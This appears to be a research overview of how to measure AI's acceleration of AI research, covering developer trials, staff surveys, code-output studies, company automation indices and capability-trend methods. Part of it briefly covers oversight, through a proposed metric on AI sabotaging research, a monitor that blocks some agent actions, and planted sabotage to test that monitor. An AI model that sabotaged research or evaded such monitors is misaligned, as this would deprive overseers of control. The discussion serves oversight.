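METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. When METR (2026) published the results in February, it warned that they were unreliable. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

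The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One held back tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

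A trial underestimates how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 2 hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to half an hour and makes no difference to the other five, reducing the total from 20 hours to 12.5, a saving of 37.5%. If the developer keeps four of the five faster tasks out of the trial, the remaining six take 12 hours without AI and 10.5 with it, so the measured saving is only 12.5%. Losing the keenest users of AI also lowers the measured saving if they are the ones it helps most.

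Some developers also failed to finish tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the tasks that are most tedious to do without AI, the remaining tasks again make working without it look too easy. Measuring the time spent on each task had also become difficult, because developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited. METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound and that AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, though the data were very weak evidence of how much.

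This problem is hard to fix. METR could randomise by developer instead of by task, so that nobody has to decide which tasks to submit. But half the participants would then have to give up AI entirely, and even more people would refuse to take part. Shorter trials with higher pay might attract more of them, but trials would still become more expensive as AI improves, because some participants have to work without it. Randomised trials therefore become harder to run as the effect they measure becomes large enough to matter.

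### Faster work and more valuable work

Surveys can estimate the speedup without requiring anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked how much more valuable respondents' work had become with AI, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question.

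One value question was how many months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many equally skilled workers without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. These questions come closer to measuring the labour uplift that matters for AI R&D, because they don't fully count work that is only worth doing when it takes little effort.

The difference can be large. In an example adapted from METR, an academic spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work that AI doesn't speed up, and 4 hours using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the academic is 3.9 times as fast. But without AI, the academic would have spent those 4 hours on ordinary work instead of building the website. If the website is worth as much as 6 hours of ordinary work, the week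 is only 5% more valuable than it would have been without AI.

A question about speed can therefore refer either to the tasks people would have done without AI or to the tasks they do now that they have it. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys are thinking of the second group, which would inflate their answers.

METR also asked one of its value questions about other dates. The median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 estimate is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed at the time, though AI was slowing them down.

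METR gives several reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and they may have unusual views about AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR is weakly inclined to think that knowing about the 2025 trial made them more realistic, but they could also have overcorrected. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could find public work by only two of them, and it was confident that both had exaggerated. Respondents' answers to different questions were fairly consistent, but that doesn't show the answers were accurate.

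METR recommends that AI companies ask about value and prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over the people who do the work. Managers at least see the output of several people, some of whom use AI more than others.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, 132 engineers and researchers surveyed in August 2025 reported using Claude for 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. They also reported that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it. If these shares are comparable, they would not have done about a sixth of their total work without Claude.

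The estimates rose quickly in 2026:

| Date | Model | Who answered | Reported productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Median 2×, mean 2.5× |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 staff, in a Slack poll | Geometric mean 4× |
| November 2026 | Internal models | Staff, informally | About 12× |

The first figure is the least stable. Individual answers for Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700% more productive, and without the highest one the mean would fall from 2.5 to about 2.2. An earlier survey of heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 had produced a mean of over 3. With samples this small, the lower mean for the newer, better model is probably not meaningful.

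Anthropic published the fourfold figure in the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. That figure is a geometric mean, while the earlier 2.5 is an ordinary mean. A geometric mean gives less weight to extreme answers and is never higher than an ordinary mean, so the increase would have been larger if Anthropic had used the same kind of average both times. But different people answered each time. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the poll was informal and that those who use AI most were more likely to answer it.

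Anthropic's wording, "productivity uplift", was also vague. Redwood Research offers a strict reading, in which a fourfold uplift means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if all its technical employees could work four hours for every hour that passed. A looser reading is that this week's tasks would have taken four weeks without AI. Someone who had used AI to build a lot of dashboards could truthfully answer "four" on the looser reading, even if their uplift on the strict reading was far lower.

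The twelvefold figure comes from informal reports that Cotra cited in November and refers to the models Anthropic uses internally. Cotra means this kind of uplift in the strict sense, but it is much less clear that the staff did.

From February to November, the staff's estimates rose about sixfold. If people always overestimated by the same factor, that growth would be accurate even though the levels were too high. Dividing by the factor of 1.5 from METR's first trial, for example, would turn the estimates of 2, 4 and 12 into about 1.3, 2.7 and 8. However, the bias has probably grown. As agents become more capable, people give them more work that nobody would have done without them, and estimates of time saved go up even if the extra work is worth little.

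#### Surveys as evidence about risk

Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including this survey.

In its original review, made public in May, METR found that the survey results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and added that its own research showed how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

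In a small survey, one miscounted answer matters, especially if the company's argument depends on nobody having said yes. According to Todd, no one in Anthropic's survey thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, even after three months of work on its scaffolding. When Anthropic asked 18 researchers about Mythos Preview, one thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of scaffolding work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the respondents.

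If staff tend to overestimate AI, a survey in which they still say it can't replace anyone is somewhat reassuring, provided the questions were neutral. METR doubted that they were, among other things.

#### A lower estimate

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought that Mythos Preview multiplied labour productivity by about 1.6 rather than 4, and according to Todd, the AI Futures Project had a similar estimate. Like Todd, Greenblatt doubts the poll because he thinks the people who use AI most were the most likely to answer, and because METR had found that developers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

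Todd also argues from time horizons. Opus 4.6 had an 80% success rate on METR tasks that take people about an hour, and those tasks are tidier than most research. Todd infers that such a model should automate less than half of a researcher's work, which by Amdahl's law makes the researcher less than twice as fast. Todd acknowledges that this limit wouldn't hold if researchers switched to projects that can use a great deal of basic engineering. Kwa used the amount of code Anthropic merged in the second quarter to estimate the uplift from coding agents alone at more than 2, which is higher than Greenblatt's estimate.

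Later events suggest that Greenblatt was too cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, whereas METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. This doesn't settle who was right about April, because Anthropic had better internal models by October and METR attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. Still, an uplift of 1.6 in the autumn would be very hard to reconcile with METR's finding.

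### Counting what people produce

Studies that use output records don't have to ask people what would have happened without AI. The longest such study of one company, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at a software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told the developers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before it is merged into the codebase.

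Output doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the firm, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the firm's April 2026 level of AI use.

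This figure depends on the method. Averaged over all the months since people adopted AI, the gain was about 1.2 times. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted gave 1.14 and 1.18, neither of which is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. All of these estimates may be too low because they leave out any benefit that reached everyone at once, such as automated code review. They may also be too high because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. The heaviest users gained about threefold and the lightest gained nothing, but very productive people may simply use AI more.

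Developers had a reason to inflate the count, since the firm had announced what it would count. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so they don't seem to have inflated it by splitting up their work. Features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues had no measure of what the added code was worth.

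Code review suffered, as the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% and the share in which a person left a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review expanded to cover 84% of pull requests. Developers did not later revert a larger share of changes, which is mildly reassuring, but problems such as code that nobody fully understands might take years to show up. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

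AI raised output by about 44% in projects the firm had started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on large projects that were ten years old on average. Differences in the age of the code may explain part of the disagreement between studies of AI and productivity.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured AI's effect on software releases as well as on coding. They combined the public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with data on their AI use, and matched AI users with similar developers who didn't use AI. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 40%. The total effect reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But the number of projects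 rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (versions published for others to use) by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, steps that still depend on people and hold up the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. An elasticity that low would limit the gain in output to about 26%, however much AI effort grew, under a CES formula that weights both kinds of effort equally. That is close to the increase in releases, although the equal weights are only an illustration.

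They also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. This is only weak evidence that the extra software is useless, because people have limited time for apps and better ones may mostly take users from older ones. An AI company that tests more ideas doesn't face this limit, because its experiments don't compete for users' time.

Counts of code are common, probably because they are easy to collect. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. According to the paper, this growth doesn't show how much more usable software people produced.

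### From software developers to AI researchers

These trials and output studies cover open-source maintainers, an ordinary software firm and GitHub users. The evidence on researchers at frontier AI companies comes mainly from the companies' own surveys. AI may speed up these researchers more than the people studied, because they have stronger models than anyone else, and much of their code serves a single experiment and never needs the careful review that a product does. But it may also speed them up less, because they have to wait for experiments to run, and writing code faster doesn't shorten that wait much.

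Developers and researchers run many agents at once, which makes even the time saved hard to define. Suppose a researcher gives five agents jobs that would each take a person 8 hours. The agents finish in 4 hours, during which the researcher works for 1 hour, giving instructions and checking results. The speedup is 10 times if measured by the 4 hours that passed, and 40 times if measured by the researcher's 1 hour of work. If only two of the jobs were worth doing, the speedups fall to 4 and 16 times. If the researcher did other work in the remaining 3 hours, that should count too.

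METR has proposed studying transcripts, which are logs of what people asked their agents to do and what the agents did. An evaluator could estimate how long each job would have taken by hand and compare that with the time the worker spent. This method would rely on a record instead of the worker's memory, but it would still count all five jobs at their full 40 hours, so transcripts are better for setting an upper limit on the uplift than for estimating it.

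A randomised trial inside a frontier company would be more convincing. METR asked its survey respondents what they would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR suggests repeating the question and then actually taking AI away from some people, so that they have a reason to answer carefully. A frontier company could lose a lot of research output this way. If AI makes a researcher 12 times as productive, a month without it loses eleven twelfths of the researcher's usual output for that month. A company that believes its staff's estimates of their own speedup therefore has a strong reason not to run the trial.

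An AI company could withhold only its newest internal model and let people keep the previous one. That would reduce productivity much less, and it would show how much each new model adds. He and colleagues couldn't measure this because everyone at the firm they studied got each new model at the same time.

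## Measuring how much of the work AI does inside a company

A company that won't take AI away from its researchers can still use its existing records to count how much of their work AI does. These counts don't depend on guesses about how fast people would work without AI, but they measure automation rather than acceleration.

### Code

Code is the easiest work to count because the systems that store it log every change. Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the company's merged code. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as many lines of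 code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The 80% covers only merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The tracing has gaps, and some of the remaining lines come from older automatic tools. The share and the eightfold rise together suggest that 80% is too low. If people had typed the remaining 20%, they would have been writing 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as much code by hand as in 2024. That is hard to believe, given that one employee reported not having written any code for about five months.

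The share of code written by AI also doesn't show whether that code replaces what people would have written or adds to it. If AI writes 90% of a company's code, people may be writing as much as before while AI adds nine times that amount, or total output may be unchanged while people write a tenth of what they used to. Anthropic is closer to the first case. Claude's code per engineer was at least 6.4 times the company's total code per engineer in 2024, so even if it replaced everything people used to write, more than four fifths of it was additional.

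How much this matters for research depends on how useful the extra code is. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and Kwa infers a much smaller labour uplift from it. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the service through which other software uses its models, by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it, and the fixes probably helped customers more than researchers. However, Anthropic doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have less reason to inflate the count than staff whose employer sets a target for it.

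Counts of written code leave out code review, which AI also does more of now. A Claude reviewer reads each proposed change at Anthropic before it merges. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Many staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all of them agree.

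### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Most AI research isn't coding, or at least not only coding, so in September 2026 Anthropic published an index meant to cover all of its AI R&D. IT之家 describes how the company built it:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into a tree with 542 nodes, from broad kinds of work down to 378 narrow categories.
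3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved.
4. A separate Claude model gave the work a level on Epoch AI's scale, from AL0 to AL5.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous.

The underlying change was probably less abrupt than the jump from 1% to 26%. The index counts work as AI-led only once it passes a threshold, so a modest improvement in the models can move many categories past it at once. In August, at least 64% of the work (90% minus 26%) was still at the collaborative level, just below that threshold, so the index could rise steeply again without a large improvement in the models.

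Combining hundreds of categories into one percentage requires weights, and reasonable choices can give very different answers. Suppose a team spends 100 hours a week on research, including 30 on cleaning data. AI then takes over the cleaning, and people spend 3 hours a week supervising it. AI now leads 30% of the work if tasks are weighted by the hours they used to take, but about 4% (3 of 73 hours) if they are weighted by the hours people spend on them now. Counting tasks instead of hours avoids this problem but could give a one-line fix as much weight as a month-long project.

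The most obvious objection to the method is that Claude rates its own contribution. Using a second Claude as the judge helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to expect Claude to overrate its contribution. The records could also inflate the ratings, because they contain everything an agent did but not what researchers worked out but never wrote down. Anthropic could test for this bias by having staff rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about the same access as its internal risk assessors, and to have them monitor metrics like this one.

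The task list is also limited to a single month, July. Keeping it fixed makes later results comparable, but a fixed list would leave out new kinds of work, such as reading agents' logs, and still include work that people no longer do. July's tasks also include jobs that people took on only because Claude could do them. If there are many of these, Claude may lead 26% of the work Anthropic does now but a smaller share of the work Anthropic would have done without Claude.

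Even a perfect index would be a poor guide to speed, because the last few percent of the work may determine the pace. Suppose AI makes any work it leads 20 times as fast and the mix of work stays the same. By Amdahl's law, raising the share of work AI leads from 0% to 26% makes the whole process 1.3 times as fast. At 95%, the process is about 10 times as fast, and automating the last 5% roughly doubles that to 20. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that if one activity that only people can do, such as setting the direction, limits the pace of research as a whole, automating it could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics.

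### OpenAI's agent-workdays

Eleven days before Anthropic's release, OpenAI published figures on how its researchers use agents. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked.

The ratio counts every 8 hours of an agent's running time as a workday, so a researcher's 40-hour week corresponds to 124 hours of agent time. This does not mean that each researcher has three AI colleagues. A single agent running nonstop for a week would run for 168 hours, and in practice researchers often run several agents at once for shorter periods. Running time is also a poor measure of output. If a new model did the same jobs in half the time, the ratio would fall by half, although the agents would have become more useful.

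OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using the Epoch AI task list from which Anthropic took its scale. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. However, the output is measured in tokens, and planning takes few of them. An agent that writes two sentences recommending that a large experiment be cancelled may affect the research more than one that writes ten thousand lines of code.

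Some of the best evidence in OpenAI's release is that researchers now ask each other for less technical help. They post less in one of the main internal channels for requesting support from other teams, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the questions. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. These signs are small, but they don't depend on estimates, and they show AI replacing work that people used to do for each other.

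Agents still often need help with longer tasks. At OpenAI, their success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The two companies' success rates aren't comparable, because Anthropic counts a session as a success only if Claude needed no correction, while OpenAI also counts tasks where people intervened. Both companies used an AI system to judge the outcomes.

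OpenAI concluded that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. The company also reported that each researcher who runs experiments was running more of them than at any time since its records began in January 2025. It noted that its compute had also grown a lot, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI.

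Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave a much simpler figure on an earnings call in early 2026, saying that AI generated 50% of Google's new code. Google writes software for search, advertising, phones and much else, so the figure gives little idea of how much AI does at Google DeepMind. It also isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 80%, which is from a later date and covers only merged code.

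### Fourteen proposed metrics

Companies currently choose what to publish and tend to measure different things. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Some measure AI's share of the work, while others cover the pace of progress or whether people can still oversee the research.

| Metric | What it could reveal | Who could collect it |
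|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI R&D tests | Whether AI could take over a task | Companies and outside evaluators |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the result | Companies and outside researchers |
| Tests in which an AI is told to sabotage research | How often the company's checks catch it | Companies |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much oversight the AI needs | Companies and outside evaluators |
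| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | How fast methods improve | Companies and outside researchers |
| Staff surveys | Which teams and tasks AI helps most | Companies, with survey designs from outside |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences choices such as launching a training run | Companies |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people have moved from doing the work to directing and checking AI | Companies, with tracking software from outside |
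| Defects in AI's work | Whether review is catching errors | Companies |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | Companies |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether fewer people can do the work | Companies, or outsiders using public profiles |
| Compute by type of use | Whether more of it goes to running agents internally | Companies, or outsiders making estimates |
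| Compute as a share of R&D spending | Whether spending is shifting from people to machines | Companies |
| List of what AI may do without approval | How much authority AI has | Companies |

Records of researchers' time are probably the most useful of these for measuring AI's share of the work. Software on a researcher's computer could classify what is on the screen, for instance as writing code, designing an experiment or reviewing an agent's output. If researchers spent less time over a year on writing code and designing experiments, and more on reviewing agents' output, that would be strong evidence of automation, and it wouldn't depend on anyone's memory. But the software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and employees might reasonably dislike being watched.

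The survey of high-stakes decisions would fill the gap in OpenAI's token counts. Each time a company approved a major training run or moved compute between teams, the people responsible would record whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change. They might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. A list of what AI is permitted to do would partly check their answers, although a company can require human approval that is only a quick click.

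Several of the metrics are much more informative together. IT之家 summarises the oversight figures in Anthropic's September release. In August, a monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by agents before they took effect and blocked about 0.002% of them. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and roughly the 50 most urgent go to a person. The low block rate could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous or that the monitor misses a lot. Planting sabotage attempts and counting how many the monitor catches would help show which is true.

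Most of the fourteen metrics detect automation only after it has happened. Test scores give earlier warning but are the least reliable guide to what happens in practice. Chan and colleagues recommend focusing on metrics that have received relatively little attention. Among those that show how much of the research AI does, they consider headcount, compute use and compute's share of spending relatively easy for companies to track.

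### Compute and staff as signs of replacement

If AI is replacing researchers' labour, a company's spending should shift from salaries to compute. Chan and colleagues propose tracking this with the capital share:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending}} \times 100$$

Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on research compute and $1 billion on researchers, so its capital share is 75%. If it doubles its spending on compute and keeps the same staff, the share rises to 86%. The extra $3 billion might pay for agents that write code and analyse experiments, which would otherwise have needed more people. But the share would rise just as much if the money paid for one larger training run and AI took over none of the work.

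A company has to break its compute down by use to tell these cases apart. The important category is internal inference, the compute used to run finished models for the company's own staff. If this grows faster than the compute used to serve customers, the cause is probably automation and not just business growth. Anthropic has made a start by reporting that AI-driven work used about 12% of its R&D compute, but the figure covers only the week of 13 to 20 July, and a large training run that week would have lowered it. A small share of compute can also represent a lot of labour. Anthropic makes a similar point about safety research, which usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model.

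Compute data can change for reasons unrelated to automation. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on these models fell by 59.2%. But work on other models grew enough to offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. An outsider who saw only the Astra figures might have concluded that research had slowed sharply.

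Spending on agents is already large compared with salaries. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by use, consumed more than $600 of model output a day at the prices customers pay, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, or more than $1.75 million a year at the same rate. OpenAI's true cost is probably lower. The twelvefold gap between the two researchers is relevant because Chan and colleagues expect useful AI to widen the differences in performance between people who use it well and people who don't. However, some of those tokens may have been wasted, so heavy use doesn't necessarily mean good results.

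Outsiders can estimate some of these trends without a company's help. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Epoch AI calculated this from chip sales and an index of how well chips run models. Counting chips would therefore understate growth in the supply of potential AI labour. But the estimate covers capacity for every purpose, and most of that capacity may serve customers.

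Headcount is harder to interpret than spending. AI may lead a company to cut researchers, but until research is fully automated, it can also make each remaining researcher more valuable. If agents produce more results than the staff can evaluate, hiring another person who can judge experiments well becomes more useful. A growing research staff is therefore weak evidence against automation. A fall in headcount would be better evidence for it, unless the company had run short of money or changed its plans.

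### Who has to report any of this

Companies disclose nearly all of these figures voluntarily. Chan and colleagues discuss two laws that come close to requiring such disclosures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of the compute used to train the models it covers. A company could meet both requirements without revealing how much of its R&D is done by AI.

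OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Publishing a full breakdown of compute or a record of major decisions could reveal a company's research strategy to its competitors. For the most sensitive metrics, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Those totals might not hide much, because there are so few frontier companies. If three companies reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the sum of the other two.

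A reporting duty would also need a way to check the figures. Companies might exaggerate automation to impress investors or understate it to avoid regulation, and they could do either just by defining tasks differently. METR's access to Anthropic is one model for outside checks. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. Even with this access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

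## Measuring whether capability progress has sped up and whether AI is the cause

To find out whether a company's models are improving faster than before, researchers score old and new models on the same scale, plot the scores against time and check whether the slope has increased. If it has, they still have to work out what caused the increase.

### One scale from many benchmarks

A single benchmark saturates too soon to show a long trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains, combines many benchmarks that are useful for different ranges of ability. It uses item response theory, a method from the design of exams, and assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

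$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. For two imaginary benchmarks with $\alpha_b = 0.2$, the formula gives:

| Model's capability | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 140 | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 155 |
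|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 1% |
| 140 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 160 | 98% | 73% |

The easier benchmark separates the weaker models well, and the harder one separates the two strongest. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, using a computer to find the values that best reproduce a table of benchmark scores. The table has many gaps because few models have been tested on every benchmark. Two models with no benchmark in common can still get comparable values, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. METR's time horizon uses a similar curve, but METR bases the difficulty of a task on how long people need to complete it.

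The ECI has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Rates of growth are easier to interpret. If scores used to rise by 15 points a year and now rise by 30, the pace of progress has doubled, provided that a point represents the same gain in capability throughout the scale.

Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks and models it hasn't released. AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable.

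### Finding a change of pace

The simplest test for acceleration fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, the date when the pace is supposed to have changed:

$$y = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\ t - t_0)$$

The score $y$ rises over time $t$ at a rate of $b$ before the breakpoint $t_0$ and $b + c$ after it, so progress has sped up by a factor of $(b + c)/b$. Analysts can choose the breakpoint or fit it to the data. Either way, a line that can bend will fit past scores at least as well as a straight one, even if the scores departed from a straight trend only by chance. A better test is to compare how well the two lines predict scores left out of the fit.

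Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran this test on eight kinds of curve: a single straight line, a line with a breakpoint, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five curves that steepen gradually. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the scores up to a certain date, checked its predictions against the scores from the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML (a test of machine-learning programming).

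On the first three measures, progress since 2023 had clearly sped up. The separate lines predicted best. In that fit, reasoning models started higher than other models and improved about two to three times as fast. Several of the gradual curves did almost as well on individual measures, so it is unclear whether the pace rose once or was still rising. Epoch AI got similar results when it adjusted for the number of releases, which can make progress look faster than it is.

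WeirdML scores showed no acceleration. Models on this test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't focused on training models for these conditions. The other three measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Acceleration may therefore have been limited to work that can be checked this way. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect.

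### Claude Mythos Preview's jump

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the company's previous trend. It was about 8 AECI points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, and a gain of that size would previously have taken about six months. Anthropic estimated the speed-up with different breakpoints and got very different answers:

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speed-up |
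|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3× |

With the later breakpoint, the steep line covers only two months and depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score, so the higher estimate deserves very little weight.

A single high score is also consistent with either a faster pace or a one-time jump. If Anthropic had trained an unusually large model, it would have moved ahead once and could then have kept improving at the old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed nine days after the announcement, was back on the old trend. This supports a one-time jump, especially since Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that training it took about $10^{27}$ operations, which would fit the industry's long-run trend for the largest models but could still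 have been a big step up for Anthropic.

Anthropic instead attributed the jump to research by its own staff. It interviewed the people responsible and concluded that they had made the advance without significant help from AI. It couldn't support this claim publicly because the details would have helped competitors. Under either explanation, AI contributed little to the jump, so Mythos Preview's score was poor evidence in April that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress.

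### Whether the units are equal

All of these estimates assume that a point represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. IQ scores have a similar problem. Test designers space the scores to fit a bell curve, and nobody has shown that the step from 85 to 100 is the same amount of intelligence as the step from 130 to 145. The ECI's spacing comes from an S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%. Other curves could fit the benchmark scores about as well and space the models differently.

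The choice of scale can greatly affect how fast AI appears to be progressing. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. Measured in hours, that increase was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, but it was only about one and a quarter doublings. A straight line on the ECI corresponds roughly to exponential growth in hours, so progress that looks steady on the ECI can look explosive when plotted in hours.

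An uneven scale could also make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose each point above 150 represents half as much real improvement as each point below 150. A company that improved at a constant pace would then seem to double its speed when its models passed 150. A scale could become uneven in this way because people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so the mix of tests changes as models improve.

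This objection has a limit, because smoothly stretching a scale can't produce a sudden acceleration. It changes the pace just before and just after a sharp bend by the same factor, so the ratio of the slopes stays the same. But analysts can't measure the pace at an instant, so they compare averages over many months. Scores pass through different parts of the scale in that time, and distortion can affect the averages.

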